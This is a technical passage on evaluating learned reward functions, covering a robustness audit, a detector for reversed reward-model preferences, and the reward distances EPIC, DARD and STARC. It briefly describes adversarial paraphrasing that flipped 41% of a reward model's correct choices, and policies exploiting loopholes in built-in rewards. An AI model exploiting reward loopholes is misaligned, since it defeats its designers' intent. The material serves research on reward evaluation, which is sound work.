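Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low risk in the audit and five with high risk. They used each one to train two language models from the same starting point, one on ordinary prompts and one on altered prompts with responses steered towards the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared each pair of language models on 100 prompts, ignoring style, format and language.

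The language model trained under alterations won less often when the reward model had a higher risk in the audit (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy was only weakly correlated with the win rate (−0.261, p = 0.47). If a gain in accuracy counts as positive, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the negative sign means that larger gains tended to go with lower win rates, the opposite of what would be expected.

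This is encouraging for the audit, but choosing five reward models from each end of the scale inflates the correlation. A measure that separated the two groups perfectly and ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of about −0.76. The correlation for the change in accuracy was not inflated this way, because nobody selected the models on that measure. With only ten models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.4, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

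The win rate measures how much the alterations hurt, since it compares two language models trained on the same reward, one with the alterations and one without. A reward that is equally bad in both cases would have a win rate of about 50%. The training prompts came from the RM-Bench chat data used in the audit, so the experiment doesn't show that the audit predicts results on unfamiliar prompts.

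### Stable but wrong

A reward that gives every response the same score passes the audit perfectly, because its confidence is 50% before and after every alteration. The drawer robot's reward would also do well, because it largely ignored the named drawer, so rewording the name would hardly affect it. Luo and colleagues did the opposite test, changing the instruction so that the preferred attempt should change too. A tester needs both kinds of test. For a chatbot, the second kind could mean adding "answer in one sentence" to a prompt and checking that the reward now favours the short answer.

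The choice of alterations limits the audit, just as the choice of judges limits an accuracy test. If customers in the new environment write in dialect, adding typing errors and web links is a poor imitation of their prompts, and good results on all ten alterations are little evidence that the reward handles dialect. Collecting a few dozen real prompts first is an easy way to find out what to imitate. The old labels also reflect the old judges' preferences, so the audit can't detect that the new users want something else.

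### Looking for unstable preferences inside the model

The audit shows how often an alteration disturbs a reward model, but not whether a particular pair from the new environment has been affected. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a detector for such pairs, which the researchers built from pairs they had altered until the reward model's preference reversed.

One method was targeted paraphrasing. The researchers found the five tokens in each response with the most influence on the score, had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. On a set of conversations about harmful requests, it reversed 41% of the choices that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had originally got right. Another method added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, which reversed 36%. (A false warning arguably does make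 an answer worse, so paraphrasing is the cleaner test.)

The detector uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to convert a model's internal vector into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and to rebuild the vector from that list. This one has 16,384 features. The researchers take the difference between the two responses' features in each pair, then train a small classifier on these differences to tell original pairs from altered ones. On paraphrased pairs, it was right 94.6% of the time, while the same classifier using the raw internal vector was right 50.9% of the time, close to chance.

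A high score on the same kind of alteration might just mean that the classifier had learned GPT-4o's style or the wording of the warnings. The researchers therefore tested the classifier on warnings and endorsements with new wording, and on paraphrases written by Claude.

| Alteration | Accuracy, familiar version | Accuracy, new version | AUROC, familiar version | AUROC, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
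| Warnings and endorsements | 93.9% | 83.1% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrases | 94.6% | 72.5% | 98.8% | 89.6% |

AUROC hardly changes for the warnings, so the detector still ranks altered pairs above original ones. The main problem is that its threshold no longer fits, which a tester could fix with a few labelled examples. But the ranking gets worse for paraphrases, which suggests that part of the detector's original success came from recognizing GPT-4o.

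Both tests use a kind of alteration that the detector was trained on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves entirely new kinds to future work, and a new environment may well bring some. The altered pairs were also ones where the preference had flipped, so the detector could do well just by detecting rewording. A tester could check whether it detects unstable preferences by running it on reworded pairs that the reward model still gets right and counting how many it flags.

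## Measuring distance to a reference reward with EPIC

A tester may have a reference reward, either because a simulator contains the true reward as a program or because people have scored a large set of situations by hand. The tester can then go beyond comparing rankings and compare the learned reward with the reference transition by transition, without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this purpose, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), and used it in the maze experiments described earlier. Two rewards can differ on almost every transition and still make the same behaviour optimal, so subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's doesn't give a suitable distance.

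### Different numbers, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping changes a reward more but also preserves the best policy. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called a *potential*, is any function that gives each state a number.

An example world has two states, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.5. Reward A gives 1 for each step that ends in state 1, including by staying there. Reward B is A plus potential shaping with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2. Reward C gives 1 only for staying in state 1.

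| Transition | A | Shaping | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

B sets the same goal as A, even though it gives a reward of 0 for staying in state 1 and −2 for leaving, because the shaping adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. If an agent starts in state 1 and stays there, the shaping adds −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which comes to −2. If the agent leaves at once and stays in state 0, the shaping adds −2 immediately and nothing more.

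The totals match because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term on the right vanishes if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, regardless of how actions affect the environment.

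A loop can earn shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the claim, which people sometimes make, that it earns none. If Φ is −2 in both states, every transition earns a bonus of 1, including every step of a loop. The agent still can't gain by looping, because it would collect the same bonus anywhere else.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other additive change may lead to an optimal policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards *equivalent* if positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same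 states, actions and discount factor.

A and C are not equivalent, although they agree in some environments. If the agent can move and stay freely, the optimal policy under both rewards is to go to state 1 and stay there. Suppose instead that the new environment always returns the agent to state 0 after it reaches state 1. The agent still gets a reward under A for each arrival, but it never gets any under C, so an agent trained on C has no reason to leave state 0. If it stays in state 0, its regret under A is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33. A useful distance should be zero between A and B and positive between A and C.

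### Step one: canonicalization

*Canonicalization* replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same however the reward was shaped. The formula is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma\mu$$

Here R̄(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random and independent of s, and μ is the average of R̄(s) over random states. All random states come from the same distribution.

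To see why shaping disappears, let m be the average potential of a random state. Adding shaping to R changes the four parts of the formula as follows:

| Part | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR̄(s′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R̄(s) | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γμ | −γ²m + γm |

The changes add up to zero. In the two-state world with uniform sampling, the average reward under B is 1 for leaving state 0, −1 for leaving state 1 and 0 overall. The canonical reward for moving from 0 to 1 is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The other values follow in the same way:

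| Transition | Canonical A | Canonical B | Canonical C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 → 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| 1 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

With many states, the tester estimates the averages from samples. This takes a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of N pairs (x, u), each a random state and a random action. For each transition in the first batch, the estimate is

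$$R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{(x,u)} R(s',u,x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,u)} R(s,u,x)$$

It leaves out the last average in the formula, which is the same for every transition and doesn't affect the next step.

The sampled states should be varied so that one wrong score has little influence on the canonical rewards of other transitions. With 100 states and four actions sampled uniformly, and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on a single transition shifts the averages by at most about 0.0025. If the sampling returned to the same few states, an error there could distort the whole comparison. Because s and x are independent, the averages also include jumps that may be impossible, such as through a wall. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes later distances, one of which takes the environment's dynamics into account.

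The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes, so two batches of 4,096 need about 17 million. For a simple task in which an agent accelerates along a line, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons of this size in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. Training policies for the same comparisons would have taken over four hours. A large neural reward model is much slower to evaluate, so a tester would have to use smaller batches and accept wider intervals.

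### Step two: Pearson distance

Canonicalization removes shaping but not scale. EPIC removes scale by using the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho\left(C(R_A),\, C(R_B)\right)}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. The table compares this distance with the one the same formula gives for the original rewards.

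| Pair | Without canonicalization | EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.38 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Without canonicalization, the harmless change looks almost as serious as the real one. Rewards that require different behaviour can be only about 0.3 apart. For example, on the three-by-three grid described earlier, the reward with the cliff is 0.27 from the reward without it.

If both canonical rewards are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between them. Each transition therefore contributes a share of the squared distance, which helps a tester find the cause of the distance. For A and C, 78% of the squared distance comes from the two transitions that start in state 0, so the tester should ask the owner whether reaching state 1 is worth anything if the agent can't stay there.

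EPIC is also a *pseudometric* because it is half a root-mean-square difference. The distance between two rewards is the same in both directions, and it is never longer than a detour through a third reward. EPIC isn't a full metric because two different rewards, such as A and B, can have a distance of zero.

Researchers still use EPIC to evaluate new kinds of reward model. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, studied rewards that measure how well a camera image matches a written goal. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a pole leaning 15 degrees left should score the same as one leaning 15 degrees right. Training the model to respect such symmetries, without showing it the true reward at this stage, lowered its EPIC distance from 0.43 to 0.28. The implied correlation with the true reward rose from 0.63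 to 0.85. On a robot reaching task, the distance fell only from 0.34 to 0.31.

For language models, the episode is one step long, so there are no later rewards and γ can be set to 0. The canonical reward is then a response's score minus the average score for its prompt, which removes the per-prompt constant. The cooking answers' scores of 4 and 3 become 0.5 and −0.5, as do the tax answers' scores of 1 and 0. EPIC's formal definition draws actions independently of the state, which here would mean averaging over tax answers to cooking questions, so the tester has to depart from it and sample responses to each prompt.

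### The regret bound

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and π\* and π̂ their optimal policies in the new environment. For finite numbers of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat{R})$$

‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the coverage constant introduced earlier, which is large if the test rarely includes a transition that π\* or π̂ often makes.

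The proof starts with the average absolute difference between the rescaled canonical rewards, which is at most their root-mean-square difference of 2D, where D is the EPIC distance. Under either policy, the average difference at any time step can be up to K times larger, and summing over discounted time divides the bound by 1 − γ. Regret involves the error on both policies, which doubles the bound to 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the original scale multiplies it by at most 4‖R‖₂.

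The distance and the proof don't depend on the environment in which the reward was learned, which makes the bound attractive for a new environment, where only K changes. But K depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet, so a tester can usually only guess K or assume the worst case. For continuous states, a similar bound holds if the rewards don't change abruptly. It replaces K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions are from the tested ones.

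The guarantee is weak in practice. An agent that collects a reward of typical size at every step has a return of ‖R‖₂/(1 − γ), and the bound on regret is 16KD times this. Even when K is 1, its minimum, a distance of 0.036 allows a regret of 57% of that return. With K = 10, the bound is 5.7 times the return. If the test covers all four transitions evenly, K is 4 for A and C in the environment that throws the agent back. The bound is then about 26, even though no policy can earn more than 2 under A. Later researchers have also questioned when the bound holds.

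A large distance doesn't prove that regret will be large. No distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because every policy gets the same return where the agent's actions have no effect. A and C are a less extreme example. Their distance is 0.29, but the regret is zero where the agent can stay in state 1 and 1.33 where it can't. A tester should treat a large distance as a reason to find out which transitions cause it.

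### Four learned rewards and a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts what training produces in PointMaze, the maze with the wall described earlier. They learned four rewards:

- one by regression, fitting a network to the true reward's values on individual transitions
- one from comparisons between five-step clips
- two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations, where one reward saw only states and the other also saw actions

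A program generated all the labels from the true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers ran each adversarial method five times and kept the best result, which if anything favoured the rewards from these methods.

They measured every distance on transitions from the first maze, then moved the wall and trained new policies from scratch on each reward, with nine random seeds. The distances in the table use random coverage and are multiplied by 1,000.

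| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, first maze | Return, moved wall | 95% interval, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | −5.19 | −6.59 | −7.14 to −5.82 |
| Regression | 35.8 | −5.47 | −6.30 | −6.83 to −5.63 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | −5.57 | −5.04 | −5.22 to −4.88 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | −27.3 | −22.7 | −22.8 to −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | −30.7 | −29.0 | −29.8 to −28.0 |

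In both mazes, the distances clearly separate the two rewards that train good policies from the two that don't. The return of the policy trained alongside the states-only adversarial reward, −5.4 in the first maze, did not reveal that this reward fails to train good policies. Distance and regret also fell together while the rewards were being learned, so the result doesn't rest only on the four finished rewards.

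Among the good rewards, the distance is less informative. With the wall moved, policies trained on the comparison reward did better than those trained on the true reward, and the intervals don't overlap. No policy can beat the best policy under the true reward, so training on the true reward must have failed to find that policy. The comparison reward was presumably easier to learn from. If that advantage comes from shaping, EPIC can't detect it, because EPIC removes shaping by design.

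The test was also easier for the regression and comparison rewards, because their training data came from the same kinds of behaviour as the coverage distribution. A test on random or expert behaviour alone can miss a false peak, as happened with the Mirage reward.

A larger experiment found no relationship between distance and performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined four methods in which a language model writes a reward as a program and revises it based on how policies trained on it behave. The researchers compared the best reward from each of five rounds with the reward built into the task, on ten robot-arm tasks and four movement tasks. Random rewards had typical distances of 0.65 on the arm tasks and 0.74 on the movement tasks, close to the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards. The written rewards were much closer to the built-in rewards, at distances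 of about 0.2 to 0.3 on the arm tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on the movement tasks.

However, closeness to the reference reward did not predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 method-task combinations, and rose in 10.

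This result conflicts with the maze result less than it seems to. The experiment included only the best reward from each round, so there were few very bad rewards to detect. Each policy had limited training, and shaping can decide whether an agent learns a task in that time. On the arm tasks, the benchmark score was the share of attempts that succeeded, not the return under the reference reward. All the test transitions also came from competent policies, so the distance didn't account for the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. The two experiments suggest that EPIC can catch a badly wrong reward but shouldn't be used to choose between plausible ones.

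### Two alternatives to EPIC

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two other distances. *Episode-return correlation* applies the Pearson formula to the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. It is easy to compute and resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with the reference reward in place of the human judge. However, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every return, so if episodes start in different states, a large potential can dominate the returns and make any two rewards look identical or opposite. In the task with the agent on a line, episode-return correlation gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

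The *nearest-point distance* is the distance from the second reward to the closest reward equivalent to the first. In practice, finding that closest reward requires training a neural network to find the best potential, which can fail. For the same pair of rewards, the estimate was 0.58. In the maze, one estimate reached 2.7, although the distance should be at most 1. The 25 comparisons on the line task took over eight hours.

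Both alternatives depend more on the coverage distribution than EPIC does. For the maze, the table shows the states-only adversarial reward's distance from the true reward divided by the comparison reward's distance from it.

| Distance | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Episode-return correlation | 22 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Nearest point | 96 | 2.0 | 50 |

When computed on expert behaviour, the alternatives to EPIC barely distinguish a reward that trains good policies from one that doesn't. Episode-return correlation can still detect similarities that EPIC misses. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between running and backflipping rewards was about 0.71 whether or not they rewarded movement in the same direction, but the distance based on episode-return correlation was smaller when they did.

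### A stand-in for the true reward

Outside a simulator, the true reward is usually in people's heads, and asking them about every transition is too expensive. The tester can instead build a trusted *proxy*, for example by training a reward on a much larger set of human labels, and measure distances to that. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality gives

$$D(\hat{R}, R) \le D(\hat{R}, R_{\text{proxy}}) + \varepsilon$$

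Suppose the proxy is at most ε = 0.05 from the true reward. A learned reward at a distance of 0.10 from the proxy is then between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward. If two learned rewards are 0.04 and 0.08 from the proxy, either one could be closer to the true reward, because their ranges, 0 to 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.13, overlap. All the distances must use the same coverage distribution. If people checked the proxy only in the old environment, ε is unknown in the new one until they score some transitions there too.

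For tasks with a visible goal, labelled images can replace a proxy model. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, its canonical version is the reward minus its average, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the original rewards. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this simplification for a simulated humanoid that had no true reward for tasks such as kneeling. They labelled each image 1 if it showed the goal and 0 otherwise, and compared the labels with the scores of an image-and-text model.

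The distance depends on the share of images that show the goal. If a model's scores average 0.30 on goal images and 0.24 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.04 within each group, the distance is 0.45 when half the images show the goal and 0.65 when 1% do. A tester should therefore compare two models on the same set of images.

The distance also didn't show how good a reward had to be for training to succeed. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four models on the kneeling task, and the distance to the labels fell smoothly as the models got larger. But only agents trained with the largest model succeeded, and they did so every time. This is limited evidence, from one task and two training seeds, but it is a reason not to reuse one task's threshold on another.

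The distance also depends on how the tester groups the data. The benchmark in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) computes the correlation within each trajectory and averages the resulting distances. A learned reward might rise steadily from 5 to 6 in a failed attempt and from 0 to 1 in a successful one. If true progress also rises steadily in both, the distance is zero, even though the reward would lead an agent to prefer the failed attempt. Computing one correlation over all the trajectories would reveal this mistake.

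A small EPIC distance does not show that a learned reward is good if the reference itself is flawed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, whose built-in rewards a robot can earn by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the built-in reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A learned reward that matched one of these built-in rewards would have a distance of zero from it and the same loophole. A tester can check for such loopholes by looking at the behaviour that scores highest under a reference before using it.

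### Clusters of learned rewards

Without a reference, a tester can still measure the distances between several learned rewards and see which ones cluster. EPIC suits this better than raw disagreement because rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons may differ in scale and shaping even when they agree about what to do. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods produced similar rewards. They add that people could examine one reward in a cluster closely and use the regret bound to apply some of their findings to the others.

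The argument from size holds only if the members make different mistakes. In the feeding task, any number of networks trained on the same data might have learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth, and they would have clustered tightly around the wrong reward. Using different models doesn't remove the problem, since language models tend to share errors too. Kim and colleagues found this tendency in every pair in a second, larger set of 349 models.

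Clusters are more useful for deciding what to ask people. If three rewards form one group and two form another, the tester can rank transitions by how much each contributes to the distance between the groups, then have people judge the top ones. A few dozen answers may be enough to reject one group. The tester should also ask about some transitions that both groups score highly, because all five rewards may share an error there.

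## Reward distances for known dynamics and sparse data

EPIC removes shaping by averaging a reward over jumps between random states, but many of these jumps can't happen. A learned reward gives arbitrary scores to impossible jumps, as in the earlier test with teleporting agents, and the averages carry those scores into every canonical reward. EPIC also doesn't use the *dynamics*, the rule that determines which states can follow an action and how often. Its distance therefore doesn't show whether a difference between two rewards matters in the environment where the agent will work. Later distances are meant to fix these faults, and one is designed for data in which most transitions are missing.

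### Averaging over possible transitions

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's final step, the Pearson distance, but uses a model of the dynamics to choose the transitions in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S'')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S',A,S'')]$$

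Here A is a random action, S′ is a state A may lead to from s, and S″ is a state A may lead to from s′. Shaping still cancels: it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, and the next two terms remove both parts but leave the averages of γ²Φ(S″) and −γΦ(S′), which the last term removes.

The last term can still contain impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. For example, in a corridor of numbered squares, an agent might only be able to move one square left or right at a time. For a move from square 5 to square 6, S′ is 4 or 6 and S″ is 5 or 7. Of the four combinations, only the jump from 4 to 7 is impossible, and it covers three squares. EPIC, by contrast, may use a jump from one end of the corridor to the other.

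Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, then trained policies on each reward. The table gives distances under random behaviour, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over five runs.

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
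| Regression on shuffled transitions | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real transitions | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

EPIC failed to separate the reward learned from comparisons and the one learned by regression on real transitions, although the comparison reward trained far worse policies. EPIC placed the comparison reward closer to the truth (165 against 182), but by only about 1.5 standard errors. DARD correctly placed the regression reward closer, by almost five standard errors.

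The second and third rows suggest that the network's high EPIC distance came from its scores on impossible transitions. Noise on transitions that never happen doesn't affect training, but it raises the EPIC distance to 529. When the regression data included shuffled, mostly impossible transitions, the network learned sensible scores for them and the EPIC distance fell from 182 to 27.3.

The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret than the ranking. The rewards at 49.7 and 63.5 had similar distances, but only one trained a good policy. In the other task, where an agent steers between bouncing balls, a reward learned from comparisons had a DARD distance of 110 and still trained better policies than the true reward (10.8 against 9.6). A distance threshold that works in one task can therefore be wrong in another.

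A tester without a simulator can learn the dynamics model from data. Using a learned model barely changed DARD in most comparisons. The exception was expert behaviour in Reacher, where the distance for the regression reward fell from 184 to 143. The expert keeps the tip close to the target, so a small error in the predicted position can change whether the arm earns the goal reward. The learned model tended to predict positions too far from the target, where the rewards were easier to get right.

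An inaccurate dynamics model can make two different rewards look identical. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions because its data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only on collisions then look the same, unless the test transitions include collisions. An inaccurate model can't make rewards that are equivalent everywhere look different, because shaping cancels under any model.

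DARD also works badly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. In the point maze from the EPIC experiments, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 195 under random behaviour and an EPIC distance of 14.8. The agent moves so little in one time step that DARD compares each transition only with near copies of itself. If two neighbouring transitions are worth −5.00 and −5.01 and the learned reward is off by 0.02, the error is trivial compared with reward differences across the maze but twice the 0.01 difference left after DARD's subtraction. Making the time steps five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 16.3.

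### Differences that never affect behaviour

Two rewards can differ even on possible transitions without affecting behaviour. For example, the slippery path leads to B or C with equal probability, so a reward of 1 for either place and a reward of 2 for B and 0 for C both average 1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Any change to the reward for an impossible transition also counts as S′-redistribution, since that transition has probability zero.

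In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. A STARC metric (the name stands for "standardised reward comparison") removes all three:

1. Apply a linear function that gives two rewards the same canonical form if, and only if, they differ by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
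3. Measure the distance between the results, for example as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues propose *value-adjusted levelling*:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,x) + \gamma V^\pi(x)\right] - V^\pi(s)$$

Here x is a possible next state, and τ(s, a) is the distribution of states that follow action a in state s. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the two value terms cancel the shaping. The result is the advantage of action a, the extra return from taking it once instead of following π.

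For a language model, this gives the same result as the adapted version of EPIC described earlier.

The two-state world from the previous section shows how the distance depends on the dynamics. Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in state 1, reward C gives 1 only for staying there, and γ is 0.5. The STARC distances in the table use value-adjusted levelling with a random policy and run from 0 to 2.

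| Environment | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves and stays freely | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| The agent can't leave state 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| State 1 always sends the agent back to state 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

In the first environment, a random action leads to a random state, as in EPIC's averages, so the canonical rewards are the same. The distances differ only by the factor of ½ in EPIC.

In the second environment, the canonical values for staying in state 0 and leaving it are −2/3 and 2/3 under A, and −1/3 and 1/3 under C. Both rewards have a canonical value of zero in state 1, where the agent's choices no longer matter. Dividing each canonical reward by its size makes the two identical, which is right, because under either reward the agent should reach state 1 as early as possible. In the third environment, C is always zero, so its canonical reward is zero everywhere and the distance is 1.

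### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if a small value guarantees a small loss. More exactly, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward R̂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

$$G_R(\pi_1) - G_R(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi G_R(\pi) - \min_\pi G_R(\pi)\right) d(R, \hat{R})$$

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward favors π₂. The bracket is the range of true returns that policies can achieve in the environment, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that range. It holds for any two policies, including a half-trained agent and a slightly improved version of it.

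A distance is *complete* if a large value guarantees that a large loss is possible. This requires another positive constant, L, such that some pair of policies of this kind loses at least L times the range times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

These guarantees cover the worst case. For example, A and C have a STARC distance of 0.58 where the agent moves freely, but they have the same optimal policy there, so an agent that fully optimizes C loses no return. The proofs also don't give useful values for U and L, which depend on the environment, so a tester can't convert a distance of 0.1 into a percentage of lost return.

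EPIC isn't sound, even though its regret bound is correct. The bound measures loss relative to the size of the reward, which may be far larger than the part the agent can influence. Suppose that at every step a robot turns left or right, and then a coin toss adds 1 or −1 to its reward. The true reward includes a bonus of 0.02 for turning left, and the learned reward includes the same bonus for turning right. The coin toss causes almost all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01. But an agent trained on the learned reward always turns right, so it never earns the true bonus, which is the only part of the true reward it controls.

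EPIC's bound holds here because a loss of 0.02 per step is small compared with rewards of about 1. Learned rewards have no natural unit, so the share of the achievable return is usually more informative than the absolute loss. If the rewards were in pounds, a user could judge the loss directly and might not mind losing 2p. Value-adjusted levelling averages out the coin's effect, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards at a distance of 2.

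EPIC isn't complete either. One reward function might give a reward only for pressing a button in one particular state, with 1 if a lamp then lights up and 0.1 if a bell rings. A second might swap the two amounts. In any environment, both rank policies by how often and how early they press the button, but the EPIC distance between them is positive. DARD has a similar fault. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment where it assigns a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

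### How closely the distances follow regret

Skalse and colleagues computed more than 200 distances for each of 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They correlated each distance with the regret from optimizing one reward instead of the other, measured as a share of the range of returns. The standard versions in the table use sums of squares for both size and distance. The weighted versions also multiply each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect.

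| Canonicalization | Standard | Weighted | Best of all versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Value-adjusted levelling performs best in every column. But weighting alone closes more than half of the gap between standard EPIC and standard levelling, and the best version of DARD slightly beats standard levelling. A poor choice can also ruin a distance, as with the version of EPIC that used the largest single difference and had a correlation of 0.052.

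The test probably favours levelling. Most of the rewards assigned each transition its own random number, so they differed greatly in ways that only redistribution removes. None of the rewards was learned from data, so the arbitrary scores that caused problems for EPIC in Reacher could not occur.

In larger environments a tester has to estimate the value function, which can make the estimated distance very inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher with hand-written rewards. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it is zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is right, but the second-target reward looks almost as bad as the random one. The researchers attribute the inaccuracy to the way the estimate adds up absolute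 errors, which means noise can only increase it. A tester can measure this noise by adding random shaping to the reference reward and estimating its distance from the original. A learned reward with an estimated distance near that value may be fine.

### When most transitions are missing

A neural network gives a score for any transition, even an impossible one, but a reference reward made of human labels covers only the transitions that people scored. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies sparse samples, in which most combinations of state, action and next state have no reward value.

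When EPIC's averages lack some of their terms, shaping no longer cancels completely, leaving *residual shaping*. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this by adding random shaping to a reward of 1 everywhere in an example with eight states. The canonical reward should be 0 whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of the canonical reward EPIC computed for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

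Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages from the transitions in the sample. It starts with

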